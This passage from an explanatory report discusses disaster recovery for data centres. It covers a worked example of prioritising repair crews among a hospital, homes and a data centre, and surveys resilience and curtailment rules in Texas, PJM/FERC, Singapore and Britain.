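Recovery plans also have to cover permits. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, a data centre ordered to run its backup generators in an emergency must still meet emissions limits. If its permit allowed only 100 hours of running a year, the site could legally run on its generators for about four days, however much fuel it had. Heavy-transport permits for a spare transformer, visas for foreign specialists and an agreed way for firefighters to make the site safe can all save time if the operator arranges them beforehand.

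### Should data centres come before hospitals or homes?

After a regional disaster, officials may have to decide which site gets the next crew. A standard scheduling rule ranks the sites by harm per hour divided by repair time, highest first. This order minimises total harm when there is one crew and each site suffers a constant amount of harm per hour until it is repaired.

Suppose a hospital takes five hours to reconnect, a district of homes takes four and a data centre takes 12, and officials put the harm from each outage at 10, 4 and 6 points an hour respectively. Dividing harm per hour by repair time gives scores of 2, 1 and 0.5, so the crew should reconnect the hospital first, then the homes, then the data centre. The total harm is then 212 points, compared with 326 if the crew starts with the data centre, followed by the hospital and the homes. The data centre comes last, even though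 its outage does more harm per hour than the homes' outage, because it takes three times as long to reconnect.

The order of repairs can change depending on how long each site can last without grid power. If the hospital has reliable generators and a day's fuel, the crew can reconnect the homes first without harming patients. But officials should be wary of relying on those generators, because a breakdown could be fatal.

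Gallino, a professor at the Wharton School, argues against giving AI priority when electricity is short, and the argument applies equally to repair crews and spare parts. Hospitals, water treatment and heating need power, while AI is a convenience in most of its current uses. Households that lose their heating also have few alternatives, whereas data centres can pause training or send users' requests to another region, and many have their own generators.

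The best argument for giving some data centres priority is that hospitals and other essential services depend on them, as the British heatwave showed. Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister, told Parliament that many digital services often share one data centre or cloud provider, so a single failure can spread across the economy (Lee, 2026, *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*). This dependence will grow if hospitals, banks and emergency services hand more of their work to AI.

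That argument supports protecting particular services rather than whole buildings. If a 200-megawatt data centre needs only 5 megawatts to run hospital records and emergency dispatch, the grid operator could supply that much and leave the training servers off. Data centre operators would have an incentive to call all their work essential, so officials should agree the list of essential services before a disaster and check it.

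Putting well-prepared sites at the back of the repair queue makes generators and spares less attractive to buy. Officials could compensate those sites or give them credit on their electricity bills. A data centre that wants faster service could also pay for additional crews and spares, so that it doesn't take a crew from a hospital.

### Rules on resilience and curtailment

Recent American rules mostly protect the grid from data centres. A Texas law passed in 2025 covers sites with new or expanded connections of at least 75 megawatts. Their owners must disclose on-site backup generators that can supply at least half the site's demand. In an emergency, the state's grid operator, ERCOT, can order those sites to run the generators or cut their demand once it has used nearly all its other reserves.

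The Texas law also requires that, when utilities have to cut customers off, they can disconnect most large loads connected after 2025. Critical industrial customers and critical gas facilities are exempt. A separate scheme will pay large sites to reduce demand with at least 24 hours' notice. The law does not require data centres to plan their own recovery.

Texas regulators have broadly interpreted their powers over data centres beside existing power plants. Developers argued that the state could only replace the capacity that such a project took from the grid. In July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case, the regulators sided with ERCOT and held that the aim was to make the existing plant's full capacity available. A data centre beside a power plant therefore can't assume that the plant will keep supplying it in an emergency.

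PJM wanted to cut power first to new data centres of 50 megawatts or more that did not bring their own generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*. On 9 October 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rejected most of the plan. *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that the commission found the curtailment rules intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory. In May, Gallino had cited PJM's reform as a sign that regulators were putting homes first.

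PJM and other grid operators sent FERC new plans in November. Some dealt with flexible demand and with rules for data centres that bring their own generating capacity, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026).

PJM also proposed that computing loads of 50 megawatts or more stay connected through brief voltage and frequency disturbances. It was responding to the mass disconnection of 22 July, which PJM puts at nearly 3,900 megawatts and Texas RE reported as roughly 3,000. Existing sites would have a year to comply. NERC submitted a separate proposal the same month (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

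Singapore and Britain have paid more attention to the data centres' customers. Singapore's Digital Infrastructure Bill, passed on 7 October 2026, requires large data centres and cloud providers to have business continuity and disaster recovery plans. The Bill covers power failures, cooling problems and fires as well as cyberattacks, according to a statement from the responsible ministry, MDDI, titled *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy*. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to S$1 million or 10% of their turnover in Singapore.

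Britain had no minimum resilience requirements for data centres as of March 2026, although it had classed them as critical national infrastructure in 2024. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make operators take proportionate steps to keep services running and report serious incidents to Ofcom, the communications regulator. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

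| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Data centres covered | Recovery plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas S.B. 6 | Law | New or expanded connections of 75 MW or more | Not required |
| PJM's disturbance rules | Proposed | Computing loads of 50 MW or more | Not part of the proposal |
| Singapore's Digital Infrastructure Bill | Passed, details to follow | 10 MW or more | Required |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | In Parliament | 1 MW or more, or 10 MW if the owner is the only user | Continuity measures required, details to follow |

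Singapore and Britain still have to write the detailed rules, which could require operators to state a survival time and a recovery time for each critical dependency. Operators could back up the recovery times with contracts, lists of spares and the results of drills. Regulators could then compare the plans to find shortages that may not be visible in any single plan, such as when ten data centres in one city all rely on the same 20 rented generators.
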